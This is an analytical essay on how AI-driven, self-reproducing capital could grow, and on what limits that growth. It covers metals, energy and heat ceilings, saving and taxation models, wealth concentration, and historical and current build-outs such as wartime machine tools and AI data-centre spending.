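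Aluminium can replace most of the copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If aluminium replaced all the copper needed for one more copy of today's capital, smelters would use about 6,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of the electricity the world now generates in a year. The world could supply that much over the time capital takes to double.

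### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike metals, which stay in use, fuel is used up when it burns. Binder estimates that the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, 500 billion barrels, went into making the capital that exists now.

He gives two limits for oil. The first is that quadrupling the capital stock would largely exhaust it. This fits the arithmetic if all remaining oil goes into building capital, since three more copies of today's stock would take 1,500 billion barrels. But vehicles and chemical plants also need oil during the build-out. Counting those uses, he estimates that one doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels and concludes that oil can support little more than one doubling. This lower limit seems more realistic.

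Gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer. Chemical plants can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, as a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out, although this would need a large scale-up. Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes and said the oil limit applies only to today's production methods.

Climate damage would come long before coal ran out. Fossil fuels now release nearly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. An economy eight times as large that still ran on fossil fuels would warm it by about 1°C every seven years. The input-output tables include no limit that would prevent this, so governments would have to decide to stop it or accept the damage.

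### Running on electricity

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would have to build solar panels, batteries or nuclear plants, which need more capital per unit of energy than fossil fuels do. Binder models this by replacing each industry's fuel with electricity, assuming that electric machines need a third as much energy. In the model, total electricity demand rises by a factor of 1.42. The table uses projected costs for 2030.

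| Source of all electricity | Maximum growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar panels without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar panels with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The figure for solar with batteries is optimistic because it assumes only four hours of storage. A reader objected that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Each added hour of storage ties up more capital. By rough extrapolation from the two solar rows, twelve hours would cut growth to about 0.27 a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years. Nuclear plants would then be the better choice, but they take a long time to build, and these rates leave out construction delays.

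Binder's overall estimate of 0.59 a year, after depletion and delays, is too high for this economy. It accounts for both poorer ores and cleaner power by doubling mining costs. Before delays, that lowers growth only to 0.70 a year, well above his results for nuclear power or for solar panels with batteries. Applying similar delays to the battery case gives about 0.40 a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Binder's August 2026 essay accordingly puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

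Better panels could remove much of this penalty. Today's panels have glass and frames that last 25 years, which is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year or two. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a system of thin plastic solar film, rolled out over the ground and replaced after a year, with batteries made mostly of iron ore. He calculates that in about ten days the system would generate as much energy as it took to build, including 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Nobody has built such a system, and it depends on a type of solar cell that is not yet in use at scale and on a battery catalyst that would need to last a year but that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

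### Land and waste heat

Solar panels also need space. Binder estimates that panels covering all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present energy use. Covering a tenth of the land would allow energy use to grow 33-fold and take up about as much area as crops do now.

Nuclear power needs little land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 20 terawatts add about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly 1% of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use keeps growing at its present pace, it will exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 400 years. At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, that would take about 20 years.

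Waste heat would cause trouble much earlier. Fifty times today's energy use, all from nuclear plants, would add 2 watts per square metre, about half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than sand does. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that growing computation is a particular danger because its heat rises with its scale and speed, and the Earth's energy balance has only a small margin. That concern is reasonable for an economy many times larger than today's, but every other use of energy produces heat too.

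The next table compares the limits, assuming that the use of metal and energy grows in proportion to the economy.

| Limit | Size of economy (today = 1) | Doublings | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil runs out | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 | Slows it while other energy sources replace oil |
| Copper runs out at today's use per machine | 7 to 8 | 3 | Slows it slightly if aluminium replaces copper |
| Gas runs out | 8 to 10 | 3 | Slows it |
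| Panels cover a tenth of all land | 33 | 5 | Takes space from farms and forests |
| Nuclear heat reaches 2 watts per square metre | 50 | 5 to 6 | Stops it unless people accept the warming |
| Panels cover all land | 330 | 8 | Stops solar growth on land |

At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, eight doublings take about 12 years. The physical ceilings therefore allow a very large expansion, but growth at that rate would reach them quickly. Using energy more efficiently would delay this somewhat, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

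### The case against easy substitution

Sceptics can accept the copper figures and still doubt that substitution would go smoothly. Binder's method measures a shortage by its cost, so a metal that makes up a tiny share of spending can barely affect the growth rate. But a factory without the right magnets cannot run its motors, however little the magnets cost. The strongest magnets need dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, and supplying enough of it for a much larger economy would mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in elements that few buyers want. Magnets without rare earths store only about a tenth as much energy. Some equipment for making hydrogen needs iridium, and the world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts of it.

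There are ways around both shortages. Mines could dump the unwanted rare earths, and another type of hydrogen equipment works without iridium. But engineers would have to redesign many products at once, and factories would have to retool while the whole economy doubled every year or two. Past substitutions were spread over decades. Binder assumes that AI would supply plenty of engineers, which would help with the designs but less with opening mines and testing whether a new motor lasts. His calculation also holds technology fixed, which rules out better mining methods, though he expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings.

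Substitution is also harder for one country than for the world, and a country cut off from the main producers of a mineral could run short of it long before the world did. Indonesia produces about 60% of the world's nickel, nearly all platinum and iridium comes from three deposits, and most dysprosium comes from southern China and Myanmar. The deep Pacific holds more nickel than all known reserves on land, but as of 2025 no company had mined it commercially, because the international regulator had not finished its rules.

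## Who would save and invest

Even with enough ore and energy, capital grows only if its owners spend output on machines instead of consuming it. That choice matters far more when capital is self-reproducing. Suppose the maximum growth rate is 0.6 a year. An economy that reinvests a quarter of its net output (what remains after it replaces worn-out equipment) grows at 0.15 a year, and one that reinvests half grows at 0.30. After 20 years, the second economy is 20 times as large as the first, and the gap keeps widening. In Solow's model, with a capital share of one third, doubling the saving rate eventually raises output by 41%, and growth then returns to its old rate.

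### How much a planner would save

Economists often study saving by imagining a planner who weighs present against future consumption. At a return of 0.6, a dollar's worth of goods reinvested today becomes $1.82 worth a year later. The planner values those later goods less, partly out of impatience and partly because people will be richer by then and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Aversion to unequal consumption over time measures how much less. With an aversion of 1.5, an extra dollar loses about 1.5% of its value when consumption rises by 1%. The planner keeps shifting goods from the present to the future until the return only just makes up for both effects:

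return = impatience + aversion × growth

which rearranges to

growth = (return − impatience) / aversion

With a return of 0.6, an impatience of 0.1 and an aversion of 1.5, the economy grows by 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, a year. It doubles every 2.1 years and reinvests 0.33 / 0.6, or 56%, of its net output. The table gives annual growth at a return of 0.6, with the share of net output saved in brackets.

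| Impatience | Aversion 1 | Aversion 1.5 | Aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.58 (97%) | 0.39 (64%) | 0.29 (48%) |
| 0.1 | 0.50 (83%) | 0.33 (56%) | 0.25 (42%) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 (50%) | 0.20 (33%) | 0.15 (25%) |

The same rule holds in Solow's economy, but there technology fixes the growth of consumption per person and the return adjusts. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, with an impatience of 0.02 and an aversion of 1.5, the return is 5%. When machines reproduce themselves, production methods fix the return instead, so the economy's growth rate depends on people's impatience and aversion.

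*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a review that puts the aversion between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. It then applies the rule to Binder's growth rates, which already account for construction delays and costlier mining. This lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year for plants running round the clock with normal downtime, and from 0.95 to 0.57 for plants that never stop. An impatience of 0.1 and an aversion of 1.5 reproduce these results. That impatience, 10% a year, is well above the 1% to 3% that economists usually assume, but it would suit people who saw about a one in ten chance each year of losing everything. Binder warns that the risk of a catastrophe could lower saving.

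These estimates of aversion come from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year. We can only guess whether the same people would save half their income if it doubled every two years, and Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy.

### What saving changes in the first doublings

Binder therefore also ran his transition model with fixed saving rates. Saving can fall below the set rate in the first years, because the planner may not cut consumption of any product below today's level. The table shows results for plants running round the clock.

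| Share of GDP saved, at most | First doubling of utilities, no construction delays | First doubling, half-year waits for new capital | Second doubling, half-year waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 more |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 more |
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 more |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% does not speed up growth, because the limit is then how fast the machinery, metals and construction industries can expand. Closing a hair salon, for example, frees some electricity but no machine tools. Saving matters more later, when the economy has the right mix of industries and can turn almost any saving into new capital. Cutting the rate from 50% to 30% makes the first doubling take about a quarter longer and the second about 40% longer.

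Binder calls 30% roughly today's saving rate, which seems high for the United States, where private investment is about 18% of GDP by his own figures. Without construction delays, the first doubling takes just under six years at a 20% saving rate, compared with 3.8 years at 30%, so the build-out would be noticeably slower at today's American rate than in his central results.

People could save much more without cutting their current consumption, by saving the gains as output grows. If consumption stays at today's level, the saving rate in the model passes 60% by the second year and nears 90% by the fourth. People would also not have to wait long for higher consumption. In an economy that could grow at 0.6 a year if it saved all its net output, people who save 70% start with less than half the consumption of people who save 30%. The high savers overtake the low savers after 3.5 years and consume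 nearly five times as much after ten. In the Solow example, consumption took 26 years to recover.

Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers. That requires a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, towards the upper end of his range of 0.59 to 0.95. At 0.59, reinvesting half would double the economy every 28 months.

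### Rivalry between firms and states

Binder nevertheless considers a saving rate of one half conservative. He argues that countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's output after two years and more than seven times as much after five. Firms that compete for market share and individuals who compete for status face similar pressure.

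Even if only a few owners save heavily, they soon hold most of the capital, and the average saving rate rises with their share. Binder's argument therefore requires only one determined saver whom no one can stop. It is less convincing for states than for investors, because a state that fears its rival would build weapons as well as factories. Weapons cannot be used to make more machine tools, so military spending slows accumulation much as consumption does. A race might also make war seem more likely, and under the planner's rule a higher risk of losing everything is a reason to save less.

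Firms, by contrast, can raise money from outside investors. A company whose owners take large dividends can still grow if others lend to it or buy its shares. Competition between firms then pushes capital to wherever it earns most, but people still choose how much to save in total.

### When workers stop saving

Other economists worry that automation would reduce saving. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, model machines that replace young unskilled workers but make older skilled workers more productive. The wages of the young fall, so they invest less in skills and physical capital. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less of both, which lowers its wages further. The decline eventually levels off, but each generation may be worse off than the one before.

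A simplified example shows how a productive economy can run short of investment. Suppose people work when young, save half their wages, and spend all their savings and the income from them when old. Output is $100, of which young workers earn $60, so they invest $30. If machines cut wages to $40 and output stays the same, the young invest only $20. The old now receive $60 instead of $40, but they spend it all, so the next generation has a third less capital.

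Sachs and Kotlikoff show that suitable policy towards different generations could make every generation better off. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off.

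Whether falling wages reduce investment depends on who owns the machines and what they do with the income. If owners spend everything before they die, investment depends on wages. If they leave most of their wealth to heirs or to a company that keeps growing, falling wages need not reduce investment. Wealthier households save a larger share of their income than poorer ones, so the example in which owners spend everything is probably too pessimistic about total saving, though not about what happens to the young.

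### When automation pays for itself

Edhan and Hellman, in a draft dated October 2026, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. They call this point breakaway. Their production function combines physical capital, K, with a blend of human and artificial labour, M:

Y = K^α × M^(1−α), where M = [(1 − β) × h × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour, β is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs, and h measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep. ρ again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between human and artificial labour. Workers, owners of physical capital and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed share of their income.

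Continued automation requires investment to replace worn-out capital and artificial labour, to maintain the AI's abilities, and to automate further tasks at a minimum pace. Breakaway occurs when

saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ required investment

Suppose output is $100, α is one third, owners save 40% of their income, workers save 10%, and the required investment is $24. Capital earns $33, and the other $67 goes to human and artificial labour. If artificial labour earns a fifth of that $67, owners save about $19 and workers save the other $5. If it earns two fifths, owners save the full $24, so breakaway has occurred even though workers still earn $40.

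Breakaway can therefore come well before machines do all the work. If owners spend most of their income, it can also come late, or not at all, even in an economy that has automated nearly everything. For breakaway to last, each further step of automation must raise owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the required investment.

Automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. In the example, suppose further automation cuts output to $95 and raises artificial labour's share of labour income from two fifths to one half. Owners then save about $25, more than before, because income has moved from people who save little to people who save a lot. Output falls if machines are worse than people at the tasks they take over. Competitive firms would have little reason to automate such tasks, but Edhan and Hellman assume a minimum pace of automation rather than deriving it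 from firms' choices.

Adding artificial labour always raises owners' saving in the model. It lowers workers' total income only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour exceeds 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third. Below that, both groups' incomes rise, and workers' savings grow along with the owners'. Near full automation, further automation shrinks total wages and the number of remaining jobs in the same proportion, so total wages can vanish while average pay in those jobs holds steady. A job needs a person until machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do 95% of tasks, a job with ten independent core tasks still has a 40% chance of needing someone.

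Edhan and Hellman also let investors choose how much to rely on workers' savings when outside money costs extra. Investors start cutting back while the savings are still worth using, because they expect wages to fall and cutting back quickly is expensive.

Edhan and Hellman do not fit their model to data, so it gives no estimate of how close any country is to breakaway. Their formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution above one between human and artificial labour, which rules out the human bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. An economy could pass the breakaway point and still grow by 2% a year, because the required investment only maintains the existing stocks and automates a little more each year.

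### Patient owners and the rest

If owners of capital do save, they may end up with nearly all wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns limited what the rich could gain by accumulating more, but that this limit disappears once machines can replace workers.

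Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 80% of its income from capital while the other reinvests 50%. After 20 years, the thriftier family is 35% richer if the return is 5%, and 37 times as rich if the return is 60%. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly all wealth would eventually belong to the richest people at the time of the switch or their heirs, and among them to those who save most and invest for the highest long-run growth.

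Income and wealth are already unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of public shares at over 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of public shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Many households in the middle hold most of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute little to building robots. From this starting point, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

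Returns would probably differ between investors too. Most people cannot invest in private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with cheap labour.

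This forecast depends on families saving for generations. In the past, heirs who spent their inheritance have limited family fortunes. Trammell and Patel reply that trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who can't spend it quickly, and that heirs who do spend would fall behind for good. Charitable foundations could also last. American law makes many of them pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but that minimum would barely slow the growth of a fund earning 60%.

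One reader of the essay argued instead that AI systems would end up owning most capital, because new forms of capital would appear quickly and AIs would understand them better than human investors. The human share would then fall towards zero, and being rich at the start would not help. This reader agreed that wealth would concentrate but disagreed about who would hold it. The argument holds only if AI systems could own property or control it in practice, which depends on laws and on how well people supervise them. Another reader doubted that capital would keep its present meaning in a world with much more intelligence, a claim that is harder to test.

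*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that most estimates of how easily firms replace workers with capital are too low for wealth to concentrate in this way. Trammell and Patel agree, but expect full automation to make those estimates obsolete. If people instead kept a few tasks essential to production, additional machines would again lower returns and raise wages, and the owners' advantage would shrink without any tax.

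### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that a heavy, progressive tax on capital would be nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It would also slow accumulation much more than it would today because, as Rebelo showed, such a tax lowers growth in an AK economy for as long as it lasts.

Using the after-tax return in the planner's rule gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The table uses a return of 0.6, impatience of 0.1 and aversion of 1.5, assuming that the government returns the tax revenue to households in equal payments.

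| Tax on income from capital | Growth a year | Capital after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 3.8 |

Even the economy with a 50% tax would double about every five years, far faster than any rich country today, but it would fall behind an untaxed rival. The tax would slow growth less if the government invested the revenue. In the extreme case, the state would own all the capital and pay everyone an income, and AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another.

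A flat tax on consumption avoids the loss because it takes the same share whether people consume now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. But it does not stop the thriftiest families from pulling ahead, since they pay little until they spend. Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax that takes a larger share from larger fortunes, especially when owners die. They expect taxes on large inheritances to reduce saving by less than taxes on the living would, because roughly half of what people leave is money they had meant to spend themselves. A tax on land would not slow accumulation, but it could raise at most the 5% or so of income that natural resources earn.

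Owners could also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, he sends all new investment to the other. With a return of 5%, the low-tax country holds twice as much of his capital as the other after about a decade. With a return of 100%, this takes at most a year. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere. Today's tax havens stay small because they have few people, but a haven full of self-reproducing capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A lasting tax would therefore need international agreement, and countries would gain more from breaking it than they do now.

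### Who would buy the output

If machines did all the work and a few people owned them, it is unclear who would buy what the machines made. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that output could double every month, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Another replied that factories can multiply whether or not consumers want their products, as in a computer game where the player builds ever larger factories on an empty planet.

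Demand can come entirely from investment. In the earlier example of steel mills and machine builders, the mills make $100 of steel a year. They use $20 of it themselves and sell $80 to the machine builders, who make $160 of machines. The two industries install all the machines, $16 worth to replace old ones and $144 worth to expand. Every product has a buyer even though households buy nothing. The sales fund the purchases, because all income goes to owners who spend it on more machines.

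Growth by reinvestment would stall if owners wanted neither goods nor machines, because firms could not sell what they made and factories would stand idle. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, models an economy in which machines can take so much of workers' incomes that higher supply in time leads to lower demand. The paper finds that carefully designed redistribution can prevent this, while blunt measures such as weakening intellectual property rights can make it worse. Such a fall in demand is a real danger if the new income goes to people who do not invest it, but lost wages alone do not reduce total spending, because the owners receive what the workers lose.

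For some time, ordinary wants could also absorb much of the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every 20 months would need about five and a half years to reach that level. But the people who most want better housing own few machines and would have no wages, so they could buy it only if governments or owners gave them an income.

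After that, growth would depend on what owners want. Readers suggested arms races and vast ideological or religious projects to remake the world, neither of which has a natural end. The reader who had asked about cars replied that such cases are far from a normal extension of today's economy. That seems right for consumer goods, where each addition eventually matters less. If extra consumption lost its value so quickly that the aversion rose to 6, the planner's rule would give growth of only about 0.08 a year, though machines could multiply at 0.6.

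## How fast production equipment has been expanded in practice

No country has doubled all its production equipment in a year or two, but individual industries have grown about that fast when someone was willing to pay for it. American machine tool makers did so in the Second World War, and companies building AI data centres are doing so now. The number of industrial robots, which would matter more for self-reproducing capital, is growing much more slowly.

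### American machine tools in the Second World War

In 1938 American toolmakers sold about $145 million of machine tools and employed about 20,000 people, according to *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a reprint of a wartime article. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the industry trade association's figures for the next few years.

| Year | Output of machine tools | Compared with 1938 |
|---|---|---|
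| 1938 | $145 million | 1 |
| 1940 | $450 million | 3.1 |
| 1941 | $775 million | 5.3 |
| 1942 (forecast) | $1,500 million | 10.3 |

On these figures, output doubled about every 14 months between 1940 and 1942. That is close to Binder's maximum for a whole economy with free labour and today's working hours, but the toolmakers had an easier task because their industry was tiny and could take steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy. The figures are also in dollars, so they include any rise in prices. The trade magazine American Machinist reports that output peaked in 1942 and that American firms made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the four decades before.

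The toolmakers grew mainly by hiring. According to the 1941 article, they would have about 100,000 workers that year, five times as many as in 1938, and an output close to $750 million. Output per worker hardly changed, from about $7,250 in 1938 to a projected $7,500 in 1941. Thousands more people made parts or whole machines in other firms' shops. Workers were available because the Depression had left many people out of work. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy, puts unemployment at 5 million even at the end of 1941.

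### Who paid, and who got the tools

The machine tool industry was badly organised for rapid growth. In 1940 Time described some 800 small family-owned firms that used little or no mass production, and reported that theirs was the first industry Washington called a bottleneck. Most toolmakers sold too little to make good use of their own best machines. Customers were waiting a year or more for delivery, but toolmakers feared overexpansion, according to another 1940 Time report. Exports, mostly to European aircraft plants and arsenals, had risen from the usual 20–25% of output to perhaps half.

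The federal government took over much of the financial risk. Stuart Rosenblatt, writing for the advocacy site American System Now, describes the role of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and its subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, which built factories and leased them to manufacturers. The subsidiary also ordered tools in bulk before it knew which factories would use them, so toolmakers could expand without waiting for customers. The tool shortage did not end at once. Rosenblatt quotes Donald Nelson, who later ran the War Production Board, as saying that President Roosevelt had become "aroused" over it by the end of April 1941.

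Mason Britton, a former publisher of American Machinist, worked out a system of priorities for who got the new tools first. He found that officials wanted new plants but did not realise the buildings would be worthless without tools. Deciding where to send the tools resembled the choice Fel'dman's planners faced, because a lathe could go to a toolmaker to make more lathes or to a factory to make tanks.

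The industry's sales totals do not separate tools sold to toolmakers from tools sold to weapons plants, but Binder's modern figure of 29 days for the industry to replace its own tools suggests that toolmakers did not need to keep many. At that speed, they and their suppliers could grow at 0.6 a year by keeping only about a twentieth of what they made. The tools of the 1940s were less productive, but even if toolmakers and their suppliers had kept a fifth, most of the output would have been left for weapons plants. A shortage of skilled workers, cautious owners and slow decisions are therefore more likely to have limited the expansion than the time tools took to make more tools.

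The expansion was also slow to reach the battlefield. Time magazine reported that most of the weapons in use in early 1942 had been made six months earlier, in plants that opened in 1941, with machine tools ordered in late 1940. Tools made in 1942 would not produce weapons for the front until late 1943 or 1944.

War production as a whole peaked in late 1943, about a year after machine tools. Under the turnpike theorem, it is best to make the machines first and the final goods later, but nobody planned this sequence carefully. The US government set up its first mobilisation agency in August 1939 and did not settle on a final structure until May 1943. *Industrial Mobilization* concludes that output could have been higher.

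The floor space of American aircraft factories grew from 13 million square feet before World War II to more than 167 million in 1943, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a National Defense University study. Their value rose from $114 million to almost $4 billion in 1944. Until 1940 American firms had built aircraft largely by hand. The official history of the Army Air Forces, in its chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, attributes much of the industry's later success to factories begun in 1940 and 1941. Assembly lines then let manufacturers employ people with little training, and output per worker more than doubled between 1941 and 1944.

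*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares how fast output grew before and during several emergencies. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before World War II and 2.8-fold a year during it. For tanks, the rate rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year. Synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the country still needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before Russia invaded Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterward.

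These cases mostly involve weapons, and several began with existing factories, such as the car plants that switched to military vehicles. Production also fell sharply once the emergency ended. The cases are good evidence that an industry can double yearly for a few years, but weak evidence that a whole economy could do so for a decade.

### AI data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four companies that spend the most on data centres, had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

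Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of spending by these companies between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. They now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If they do, their yearly spending will have doubled in about 14 months, much as the toolmakers' output did in 1940–42.

| Company | Planned spending, 2026 | Spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
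|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The last two columns come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites figures from the Financial Times. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

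Total spending is an imperfect measure of AI equipment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, points out that Amazon also builds warehouses, and that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its plant and equipment at the end of 2025. But the companies increasingly rent data centres that other firms build, which may not appear in their own spending.

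Computing power has grown faster than the money spent on it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite a seven-month doubling time for computing power, about half the doubling time of the four companies' spending in 2025–26. New chips do more calculations per dollar, so the same budget buys more capacity every year. Technical progress helped buyers of machine tools much less in 1941.

### Revenue and borrowing

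Until recently the companies could pay for their data centres out of their other businesses. In the first nine months of 2025 they spent $257.4 billion on buildings and equipment, and their operations brought in $401.7 billion. In the same months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion and their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, on the Turkish finance site hisse.net. Fitzgerald puts spending in those months at more than $515 billion, perhaps because he counts some leased equipment.

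Spending therefore rose by 93% and cash from operations by 24%. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. Bond money goes into the same accounts as revenue, so nobody can say which servers it paid for. Cash from operations could in principle have covered nearly all the spending over the nine months, but in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more than their operations earned.

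The gap between data-centre spending and operating cash flow will probably widen. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. Spending at that level depends on investors staying willing to fund it, and the four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after they reported their third-quarter results. AI services do earn revenue, and Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% over the year. But if spending keeps growing several times as fast as operating cash flow, outside money will have to cover a larger share each year. In Binder's one-equation model, the automated sector soon reinvests more from its own output than it receives from outside, but the data centres have not reached that point.

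### What the boom adds to American growth

James Knightley of the bank ING calculates that spending on information equipment, software and data centres equalled about half of American GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. AI investment contributed less than that to growth, because the United States imports much of this equipment and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

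Soto and colleagues estimate AI's net effect on GDP growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth and the imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth. The estimate is rough because the categories include ordinary office computers and power lines unrelated to AI.

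GDP grew much faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%. AI hardware explains little of that growth once imports are subtracted. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

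The world can be building a lot of equipment even when the net figure is small, since, by Chinn's calculation, much of the extra production takes place in the countries that make the chips and servers. For the models, this means that the American boom relies on foreign factories that could expand in time, whereas Binder's calculation allows no extra imports.

### Where more money has not been enough

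Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to use, not because it lacked funds. A company that wants to spend more but has to wait for its suppliers is in much the same position as an aircraft maker waiting for lathes in 1941.

Memory is one of the scarce parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to get data quickly, and Soto and colleagues describe it as becoming a binding constraint as AI models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind. New memory plants take a long time to build, so extra orders raise prices before they raise output.

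American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades, according to *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, an opinion column in the National Memo. If machines were making machines ever more cheaply, prices should fall as production expands. The increase suggests that demand has outrun what chipmakers can supply, which gives some support to the reader of Binder's series who doubted that more money could speed up the chip industry.

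Construction depends on people more directly. The same column describes widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, which it attributes partly to the deportation of many of them. It also says that construction of business buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter while investment in information equipment rose at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). High mortgage rates explain much of the weakness in housing, but the overall pattern still looks like an early version of the bidding for builders and materials that Binder expects.

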